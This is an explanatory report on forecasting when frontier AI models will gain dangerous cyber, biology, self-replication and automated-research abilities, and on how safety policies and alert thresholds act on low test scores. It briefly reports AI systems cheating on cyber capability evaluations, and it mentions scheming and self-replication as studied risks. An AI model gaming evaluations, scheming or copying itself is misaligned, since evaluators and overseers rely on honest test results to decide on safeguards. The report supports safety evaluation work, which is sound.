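The evidence on AI research is too limited to trace a rise from near zero. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on average than people on machine-learning research tasks, but in two cases its best attempt beat the best solution by a human expert. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below Anthropic's engineers at automated AI research and development, and said that outside testing supported this. The two results don't form a trend because Anthropic was judging a much broader job than the tasks given to Gemini.

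### How quickly low scores rose

The sharpest rises between releases came on the replication test. Scores on the software tasks took about a year and a half to rise from under 5% to over 40%, and scores on RepliBench took more than two years to pass 60%. Those longer periods cover several model generations, so progress from one model to the next wasn't necessarily slow.

In biology, scores on written tests rose steadily from a level that was already well above zero. It is harder to say what happened to the null results on uplift, because the later trials measured other things. Teams in Mouton and colleagues' study wrote attack plans, while participants in Hong and colleagues' study did laboratory work, so we can't use either result to update the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a July 2026 release of the Virology Capabilities Test and only the 107 of its 279 questions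 that need no images, so its written-test scores may also not be comparable with those of earlier models on the original test.

Automatic grading probably helps explain why some scores rose so fast. A program can quickly check whether a copied model answers a request, and Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments. Developers can also use automatic checks to train models on similar tasks, since reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Installing software and fixing servers are ordinary engineering jobs that developers want models to do well, so models could get better at replication without anyone training them for it.

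A laboratory trial gives much slower feedback. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A null result from such a trial can remain the latest evidence for several model generations because nobody has had time to repeat the trial. However, tasks that are easy to grade also tend to be done on a screen, so the existing results can't separate the effect of how easy a task is to grade from the effect of whether it requires physical skill.

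Some laboratory work now requires less manual labor. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory robot and its instruments, while people designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. But a trial in which novices do everything by hand would not measure what a model can do with automated equipment.

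## Forecasting the next model from models that still fail

A developer whose model scores near zero usually also has the model's scores on easier tests and the results of earlier models, and it can train the model further and test it again. Researchers have tried to use each of these to forecast when a later model will succeed. So far they have tested the most carefully designed methods only on harmless tasks, and their forecasts for cyber attacks predicted slower progress than occurred.

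### Fine-tuning today's models

Fine-tuning can let a weak model do what only a stronger one can do from a prompt. The amount of fine-tuning it takes may then show how far away the stronger model is. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, built a forecast on this idea. They measured a model's general strength by its pre-training loss L, which falls as models improve. They assumed that the score on a task stays flat until the loss drops below some point E, then rises in a straight line:

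score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. Fine-tuning on the task raises E, so weaker models begin to improve, and more examples raise it further. A simple formula fitted the shift well:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are constants for the task. To get a forecast, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

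Suppose that α is 1 and that E, the loss at which models start to improve, is 2.2 after training on 10,000 examples, 2.1 after 1,000 and 2.0 after 100. Each tenfold cut in the data lowers E by 0.1, so the forecast E for a prompt with ten examples is 1.9. A model with a loss of 2.05 would do no better than chance with that prompt, but it would beat chance after training on 1,000 examples.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judgments of whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). They fitted the formula to checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance on all four. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to find where improvement began. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of that point, which met the researchers'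 standard for success.

They also withheld the later checkpoints to see how early the forecasts would have worked. The longest lead was 4.3 times the training compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure slightly overstates the lead, because it counts the earliest successful forecast even though a later one narrowly failed.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a lead of four times the compute gives about 18 months' notice, and a lead of 1.9 times gives about eight. Better training methods also lower the loss, so the real notice would be shorter.

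A harder trial used LLaMA 2 and the programming benchmark APPS. The prompted models solved 0.04% of problems at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but they couldn't check this because no larger LLaMA 2 existed. The predicted point was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion model. An error of 0.1 nats would still count as a success, but on that curve it corresponds to a nearly threefold error in model size.

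No one seems to have published a test of this method on a dangerous capability. The most useful training sets in the study often had a few hundred examples, and few people could supply that many demonstrations of a complete network attack. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents that must combine many skills. Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect anything a developer adds later. Reasoning training let DeepSeek's models do much longer tasks, and a forecast based on pre-training loss would probably have missed that improvement.

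### Shared ability scales

A model that scores zero on one test will have other scores, and item response theory can combine them. In its simplest form, which Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply to coding agents, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty β:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model with an ability of 0 succeeds about 88%, 50% and 2% of the time on tasks with difficulties of −2, 0 and 4, so ten attempts at the hardest task will probably all fail. Those failures show only that its ability is well below 4, but its results on the other two tasks place it near 0. The formula predicts that the next model will succeed on the hardest task 12% of the time if its ability is 2, and 50% of the time if its ability is 4.

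This works only if the difficulty of the hardest task is known. Researchers can estimate it from the results once at least one model has succeeded, but if every model has failed, they can't tell a difficulty of 6 from one of 60. Ge and colleagues get around this by predicting difficulty from the task's instructions, test cases, reference solution and surrounding code. On four coding benchmarks, their predictions for unseen tasks beat a baseline that used each agent's average success rate. They also treat an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's, which lets them predict results for new combinations of the two. But they can't predict anything about a model that isn't in the data, so forecasting the next model still requires extending a trend.

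Epoch AI's index of cyber-attack capability combined about fifteen benchmarks in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version with 34. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in a field to get an index for that field. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, but the index could still rank one above the other if both have enough other cyber scores.

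On the June index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI calculated these figures after both models were released, so they measure how far off a forecast based on the trend would have been. Someone extending the trend in April 2026 would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview around November.

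Even that might overstate what a forecaster could have seen in April. Many of the older benchmarks were close to their maximum scores, and much of the evidence for the jump came from the newer ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's own index were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's position on the index less certain, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of part of the model's system card. Anthropic also looks for acceleration by dividing the index's recent slope by its earlier slope, but this can detect a change only once the models that show it exist.

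A single number also hides uneven progress. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, but the rest could include the one skill a model still lacks to complete an attack. Before April, models were good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. An index that averaged the two would not have shown how much a single improvement could change.

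### A cyber forecast made in advance

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published one of the few forecasts that we can compare with actual results. They predicted scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. They fitted a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings come from users choosing between pairs of answers. Unlike some other methods, this one doesn't need the amount of training compute, which most developers no longer disclose.

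The approach was first tested on 38 models and six general benchmarks by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points. Replacing Elo with a factor calculated from benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked the necessary scores. Some test periods were only two months long, so the test gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

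Forecasters predicted a Cybench score for January 2026 of 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available scaffolds. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 89%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 100%, according to hugobowne in *Cybench*.

Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, so these scores may be a little high. But even if both models had failed the five missing tasks, they would have scored 78% and 87.5%. The forecast for January was therefore too low, and a score of 90% probably came about ten months earlier than the best guess and before the interval began.

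The researchers had warned that this could happen. Nearly all their data came from models that improved mainly through more pre-training, and OpenAI had just introduced its first reasoning models. Epoch AI later found that once reasoning models arrived, the frontier of its general index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which extends a similar scale to October 2028, calls its forecast naive and warns that another such change could make it wrong.

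### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. Ge and colleagues cite a finding that gives this some support, which is that a task's estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need for it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates how long an expert would take on each of its narrow cyber tasks, fits a curve to models' success rates, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

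In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were isolated exceptions or the start of a faster trend. In July, it called the jumps among the largest it had seen since it began testing.

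The February estimate had looked fairly solid. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks gave a similar 4.2 months. But leaving models out only tests how well the line fits past models, so it doesn't show how close the next one will be to it.

The newest models' horizons are also hard to measure. Only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

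Other groups have found similar doubling times but very different horizons. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of six minutes at 50% success for the best models in June 2025. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reported that Lyptus Research, a safety organisation, found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models Lyptus tested, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had horizons of just over three hours, above both trend lines. Extending Peters's trend to February 2026 gives a horizon of only about 18 minutes.

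The two studies used different tests, so most of that tenfold gap may not reflect progress. Peters gave models a single attempt, while Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task and worked with ten security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The gap is a good reason not to compare a horizon from one study with a task length from another.

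Within one study, a horizon can turn a zero into a rough forecast. Suppose that the chance of success on a task of t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^1.5)

where h is the horizon at 50% success. The exponent is only an illustration, not the institute's estimate. The table applies the formula to a task that would take an expert 20 hours, starting with a model whose horizon is two hours.

| Horizon at 50% success | Success on the 20-hour task | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Months needed, doubling every 8 months | Months needed, doubling every 4.7 months |
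|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 20% | 10% | 16 | 9 |
| 16 hours | 42% | 0.5% | 24 | 14 |
| 32 hours | 67% | under 0.01% | 32 | 19 |

The first model would probably score zero out of ten. After one doubling, to four hours, its successor would have an 8% chance of success per attempt and would still fail all ten attempts 42% of the time. After another doubling, a score of zero would be unlikely.

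The forecast depends heavily on the exponent, which describes how quickly success falls on longer tasks. With an exponent of 1, the two-hour model would succeed 9% of the time instead of 3%, and with an exponent of 3, only 0.1%. The institute says its tasks aren't long enough to show how sharply the newest models' reliability falls, so this part of the forecast is largely a guess.

The estimate also depends on whether a report gives the 50% or the 80% horizon. Under the same formula, a model with a two-hour horizon at 80% success has a horizon of about five hours at 50% success, and it would complete the 20-hour task 11% of the time. Someone who mistook the two-hour figure for the 50% horizon would underestimate the model's chance of completing that task by a factor of almost four.

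### Cheaper proxy tasks

When every model fails a test, evaluators could also use easier tests in its place. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used about 100 short questions to predict scores on four long agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. They chose the questions whose results best tracked the agent scores, then fitted a linear formula. The predictions were off by under four percentage points on average and cost less than 1% as much as running the full benchmarks.

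They tested the formula by leaving out each of 14 models in turn and predicting its score from the other 13. Those 13 could include newer and stronger models, so this tested interpolation rather than forecasting. The average error of nearly four points is also too large to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds 3% of the time.

The problem is more serious when every model fails the target task. If all the target scores are zero, scores on the easier questions have nothing to correlate with, and the fitted formula predicts zero for the next model too. The same objection applies to proxy tasks for emergent abilities, on which Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported good predictions using smaller language tests. Berti and colleagues, who describe that work, also mention a neural network trained on past experiments that explained over 95% of the variation in scores. However,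 the test split the records in the standard way, so the training data may have included closely related models.

Some proxies can detect differences even when accuracy is at chance. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that on two tasks, HellaSwag and COPA, small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still correlated strongly with those of large models. That correlation could help a developer choose between training datasets, but it doesn't show when a model will first succeed at a task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions another method, rBridge, which weights a small model's errors using a frontier model's reasoning on the task. If no frontier model can do the task, good reasoning would have to come from another source.

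One study did test its forecast on later checkpoints, though only within a single training run. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, predicted how well checkpoints of a 2.5-billion-parameter model would use software tools after further training. They based the predictions on scores on 20 ordinary benchmarks and the gap between pass@16 and pass@1, which shows how much a model can do occasionally but not reliably. They fitted their formula to checkpoints from before step 500,000 and applied it unchanged to later ones. They wanted to know when more pre-training would stop helping. Evaluators might use the same gap to judge what further training could bring out, but the gap is zero, and so uninformative, if all 16 attempts fail.

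In biology, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's harmful uplift from its public benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials with people. This would save months, but nobody has enough trials to fit the regression. Ten benchmarks would require estimating ten coefficients, and there are only a handful of uplift trials, which measured different things.

### Precursor skills

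In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes looking for precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. Pistillo suggests that standards bodies agree on a list of these skills for each danger and that developers treat them as a last warning before the real limit. The paper's only worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

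If a task requires a skill, a model's lack of it is better evidence than a zero on the whole task, because evaluators can usually measure a small skill with many quick attempts. But it is hard to show that the skill is necessary. Højmark and colleagues' agents often reached the right answer without passing the expected milestones, and a model might get around a missing skill in the same way.

Finding a precursor is weaker evidence because it doesn't show when the larger ability will appear. In the self-replication test, a warning based on the first break-in to the target computer would have come with GPT-5, but GPT-5.1 still produced no working copy and only GPT-5.4 did. Triggering the flaws in ExploitBench would have been no better as a warning, since Anthropic found that every model could do it. No one has tested Pistillo's proposal by naming the precursors first and then waiting for the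 larger ability to appear.

### Warning signs during training

A developer can also watch for signs inside a model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to predict that one token will follow another because it did so earlier in the text. To perform induction, small language models first develop a component that looks back at the preceding token. Howe measured how strongly that component had formed and raised an alarm when the measure passed a fixed level.

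The main experiment trained 30 small networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came first in every run, typically by 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. The order in which the alarms came almost perfectly matched the order in which induction appeared. A rule based on training loss predicted that order just as well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

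Howe then fixed the rule, including a 300-step window for the forecast, and applied it to new runs. The ability appeared within the window in ten of ten runs of a wider network and nine of ten in a new artificial language. Changing the learning rate or batch size changed the amount of warning, but across 80 runs the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared. For an ability that appeared on day 60 of training, that would be about nine days' notice.

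This work stands out because it tests for false alarms. Howe trained networks that could never learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. At first there were no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which the early component was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required a slight improvement in the model's behaviour at the same time.

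Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when using the right signal for each language. By the rule of three, that still allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The ten failures in the specially designed language seem more instructive, because tests limited to runs in which the ability eventually appeared would have missed the weakness.

These experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, at a far smaller scale than frontier training. Howe knew which component comes before induction, but nobody knows which components come before most dangerous abilities. A frontier developer also usually has only one full-size run and no blocked runs for comparison. In earlier experiments on a different kind of task, the monitor with the fewest false alarms stopped giving useful warning when the training method changed, and developers change their methods often. The early component did appear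 before induction in three families of public language models, which suggests that the order isn't peculiar to tiny networks. But the public checkpoints were too far apart, and too few runs shared the same settings, to test the timing.

### Lead time, false alarms and missed jumps

The table compares the indicators by what researchers have actually measured.

| Indicator | Notice given | False alarms | Missed jumps | Tried on a dangerous capability |
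|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the training compute | not counted | forecasts failed when made earlier than that | no |
| Ability scales | months to years, by extending a trend | not counted | Cybench rose faster than forecast; Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead | yes, cyber |
| Time horizons | months to years, by extending a trend | not counted | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | yes, cyber |
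| Proxy tasks | usually none; later checkpoints in one test | not counted | unknown | no |
| Precursor skills | unknown | would have included GPT-5.1 on replication | unknown | only in hindsight |
| Signs during training | about the last 16% of the time to emergence | 0 of 33 with the right signal, 10 of 10 with the wrong one | none in the main experiment | no |

Trend methods give the longest notice, but they can be wrong by more than the gap between two models. If a model arrives seven months early on a trend that doubles every 4.7 months, its horizon is 2.8 times the forecast. In the 20-hour example, its success rate would be 54% instead of the forecast 20%. If it arrived 3 or 13 months early rather than seven, the ends of Epoch's interval, the rate would be 33% or 82%. Unlike trends, step counts and severity levels can show which stage is holding a model back, but they don't give a date.

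Trend forecasts can also be too high. An ability scale based on overall scores would have predicted similar results for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, but Mythos 5 never completed it. Nobody has counted how often forecasts are too high. Without that count, a developer can't tell how much to trust a forecast, whether or not it warns of a dangerous capability.

Suppose one new model in five brings a large jump on a dangerous-capability test, and an indicator catches 80% of the jumps but gives a false alarm for 20% of the other models. Half of its alarms would be false. If it gave no alarm, the chance of a jump would fall from 20% to about 6%, a useful reduction that still leaves a non-negligible risk. If it caught only half of the jumps, the chance after no alarm would still be about 14%.

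## How safety policies act on a low score

Between tests, a developer has only an old score and, at best, an uncertain forecast. Its safety policy is supposed to specify what it may do in that period and when it must test again. In practice, the published policies leave much of this to the developer's judgment, and few quantify how much improvement a developer must allow for when relying on an old score.

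### What a score below the threshold permits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The policy calls for stronger safeguards only when a model crosses a threshold. None of the four covers cyber attacks. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic had put off defining a cyber threshold and then dropped the category in February 2026. A cyber score, whether low or high, therefore has no formal effect under the policy, although Anthropic still runs cyber tests and chose to restrict Mythos Preview.

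Anthropic sets no expiry date for a low score. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. The latest report can therefore be describing models from seven months earlier by the time the next one is due. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Someone at the company has to recognise such a jump, and a hard test on which both models score zero would do little to reveal it.

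OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the version that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, has two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI ties new assessments mainly to events, such as a new frontier model or a major change in how people can use an existing one.

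Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single cyber threshold, which depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching this threshold, because OpenAI's level describes what the model can do rather than the damage that would follow.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with margins more directly. Signatories define levels of risk and leave a safety margin for abilities their tests failed to bring out and for improvements made after testing. They run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a given amount of training compute, and normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. But the code doesn't specify a size for the margin, so two signatories could leave very different ones. California's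 AI safety law doesn't settle the size either because, as Anterola and colleagues note, it penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

### Alert levels

An alert level is a score set below the real threshold to give the developer time to react. Google DeepMind's version, the alert threshold, is meant to flag a model that could reach the real threshold before the next round of tests.

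METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies behind the frontier, uses two scores. The first is the early warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the ability would score, and the margin is the distance between the two. Companies following the draft retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and at least every six months.

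To choose the margin, a developer can start from the pace of progress. If an ability doubles every d months and t months pass before the developer can act on new results, the ability grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

AISI estimated in February that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, which is growth of about 2.4 times in six months. Suppose that safeguards must be ready before a model can complete ten-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. An alert level that gives six months' warning would be about 4.1 hours. A model with a four-hour horizon would fall just below it, and at that rate a successor six months later would have a horizon of 9.7 hours.

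That calculation allows only for the wait between tests. The table adds three more allowances, one at a time. The two months for building safeguards are an assumption. The other two allowances come from Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview and AISI's comparison of token budgets.

| What the margin allows for | Total factor | Alert level for a ten-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months until the next test | 2.4 | 4.1 hours |
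| Also two months to build safeguards | 3.3 | 3.1 hours |
| Also a model seven months ahead of the trend | 9.1 | 1.1 hours |
| Also a test with 2.5 million tokens when attackers have 50 million | 64 | 9 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a horizon of 16 minutes at the smaller budget, so it would have triggered the last alert level despite never completing even The Last Ones. Most of that excess caution comes from testing with too few tokens. A developer that tests with a realistic budget can drop the factor of seven and return to an alert level of about an hour.

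The margin also depends on progress continuing at the same pace. If the doubling time halved, six months would bring a 5.9-fold increase, and the alert level in the first row would fall from 4.1 hours to 1.7. A compute trigger adjusts to faster progress better than a fixed schedule does. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold per year at the normal pace and 81-fold at double that pace. At the normal pace, compute would take 7.6 months to reach a fourfold trigger, so METR's six-month limit would apply first. At double the pace it would take 3.8 months, so the compute trigger would require a test before the six-month limit.

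None of this works if the alert depends on a test where the model scores zero. The developer needs a measure that changes as models improve, so METR lets companies substitute easier tasks that test for prerequisites of the dangerous ability.

### A trigger at the first completed cyber range

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum standard under which all companies would apply stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, was distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would fix the scaffold and the number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. Higher levels would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into hardened targets.

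Anterola and colleagues didn't want the trigger to depend on one lucky run. They therefore require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a success rate, to be above zero. But this doesn't guard against a single noisy result at all. After one success in n attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which is 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.025% for a hundred. Both are above zero. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. So the rule is the same as "at least one success", whatever the number of attempts. A higher confidence level wouldn't help, because a model whose true success rate is zero can never succeed, and a single success therefore rules out zero completely.

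This may not matter much if the success is real, since one completed attack shows that the model can complete one. False successes are the bigger problem, and AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The table shows how often three possible rules would set off the alarm in ten attempts.

| Successes required in ten attempts | Rate of 1% per attempt | Rate of 5% | Rate of 20% |
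|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 9% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1% | 32% |

Suppose faults in the test make an incapable model appear to succeed 1% of the time. Requiring two successes nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses a model with a true completion rate of 20% in 38% of tests, compared with 11% under the one-success rule. It seems better to keep the one-success rule and have someone read the log of the successful run before the safeguards start.

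Anterola and colleagues considered a positive cutoff, such as a 5% completion rate, and rejected it because someone would have to justify the number. The number of attempts needs justifying too. A model that completes the range 1% of the time would set off the alarm in 10% of ten-attempt tests and 63% of hundred-attempt tests, so a company that chose its own number of attempts would in effect choose its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues also list models that failed all ten attempts as having completion rates below 5%, although ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%.

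The proposal leaves no margin, because the alarm goes off only when a model can already complete the attack. Opus 4.6 would have passed with zero out of ten, and Mythos Preview would have set off the alarm two months later. Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so an alarm set at half the steps would have gone off in February, though that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight.

### Tests that stop too low

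An alarm also depends on having suitable tests near and above the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing all dangers on a single scale. Evaluators estimate how dangerous the model is by taking the highest level that any test detects. A test never detects a level beyond the model's ability, and only sometimes detects one within it. The estimate is therefore a lower limit on the danger, and it can be low either because the model is weak or because the tests missed what it can do.

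If the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that the evaluators notice the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level count.

Suppose that each level is one doubling of ability and that the sensitivity is 1 everywhere. Evaluators would then have a 63% chance of noticing the crossing when the model is one level past the threshold, 86% at two levels and 95% at three. Without tests for the first two levels above the threshold, the chance would stay at zero until the model passed both, and would reach 95% only at five levels. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, the missing tests would delay detection by more than nine months.

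Tests that stop at the threshold never trigger an alarm, however capable the model becomes, and if they stop one level above it, the chance of an alarm is at most 63%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests just beyond current models and tests for much more severe dangers, so that a sudden advance can't take a model beyond the range of all of them.

The model makes strong assumptions, including no false alarms and a single scale, which fits the uneven progress in cyber skills badly. Evaluators would also struggle to measure r. But the basic problem does occur. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its ability, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on earlier trends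 and information from Anthropic.

### Two decisions in late 2026

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. On 20 October, METR published an assessment of this claim by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

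This is an inability argument, so it weakens as models become more capable. If the reassurance had come from safeguards, some of it might have carried over to the next model. Anthropic's own list of the case's limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

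Three weeks later, Anthropic took a different approach to its threshold for automated research. One way to meet that threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating research, with further acceleration likely. On 9 November, the company judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

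The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic had a good reason not to wait for observations, since faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is over. In an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

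Even the observed pace was disputed. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models at that time was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. For October, METR estimated about double the earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That range is too wide to settle whether the true figure is above or below two, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research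 right now*, read the same assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

An expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models. It is also unclear how much the determination requires Anthropic to do. The company must get an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold, but its determination did not name such a model. It has promised to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. It did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could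 keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### The case against early triggers

Early triggers take up time that evaluators could spend on better tests. Anthropic's first policy required testing every three months, and the company found that its teams prioritized frequent testing over thorough testing. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024. The same revision dropped a required sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous one, because Anthropic thought the science of evaluations couldn't yet support a precise figure.

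False alarms are another problem. Anthropic originally planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously, but later decided that the levels of ability it had in mind didn't justify those safeguards. Delay also harms people who would use the model well, including defenders who want to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

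These are good objections to stopping development at every alarm, but an alarm can prompt a milder response. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint that led to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. If half of all alarms are false, a response is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in a real case is more than twice the burden it imposes each time. Further testing or a limited release to defenders would probably meet that standard for a serious cyber capability, but a halt of several months might not. In its current policy, Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, but it hasn't yet done so.

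The difficulty of calculating a buffer doesn't justify leaving one out, because the less a developer knows about the next model, the more room it needs. When Anthropic (2026) explained why it had dropped the sixfold figure, it called the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Eighteen months after that revision, the number of Firefox exploits jumped from two with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview.
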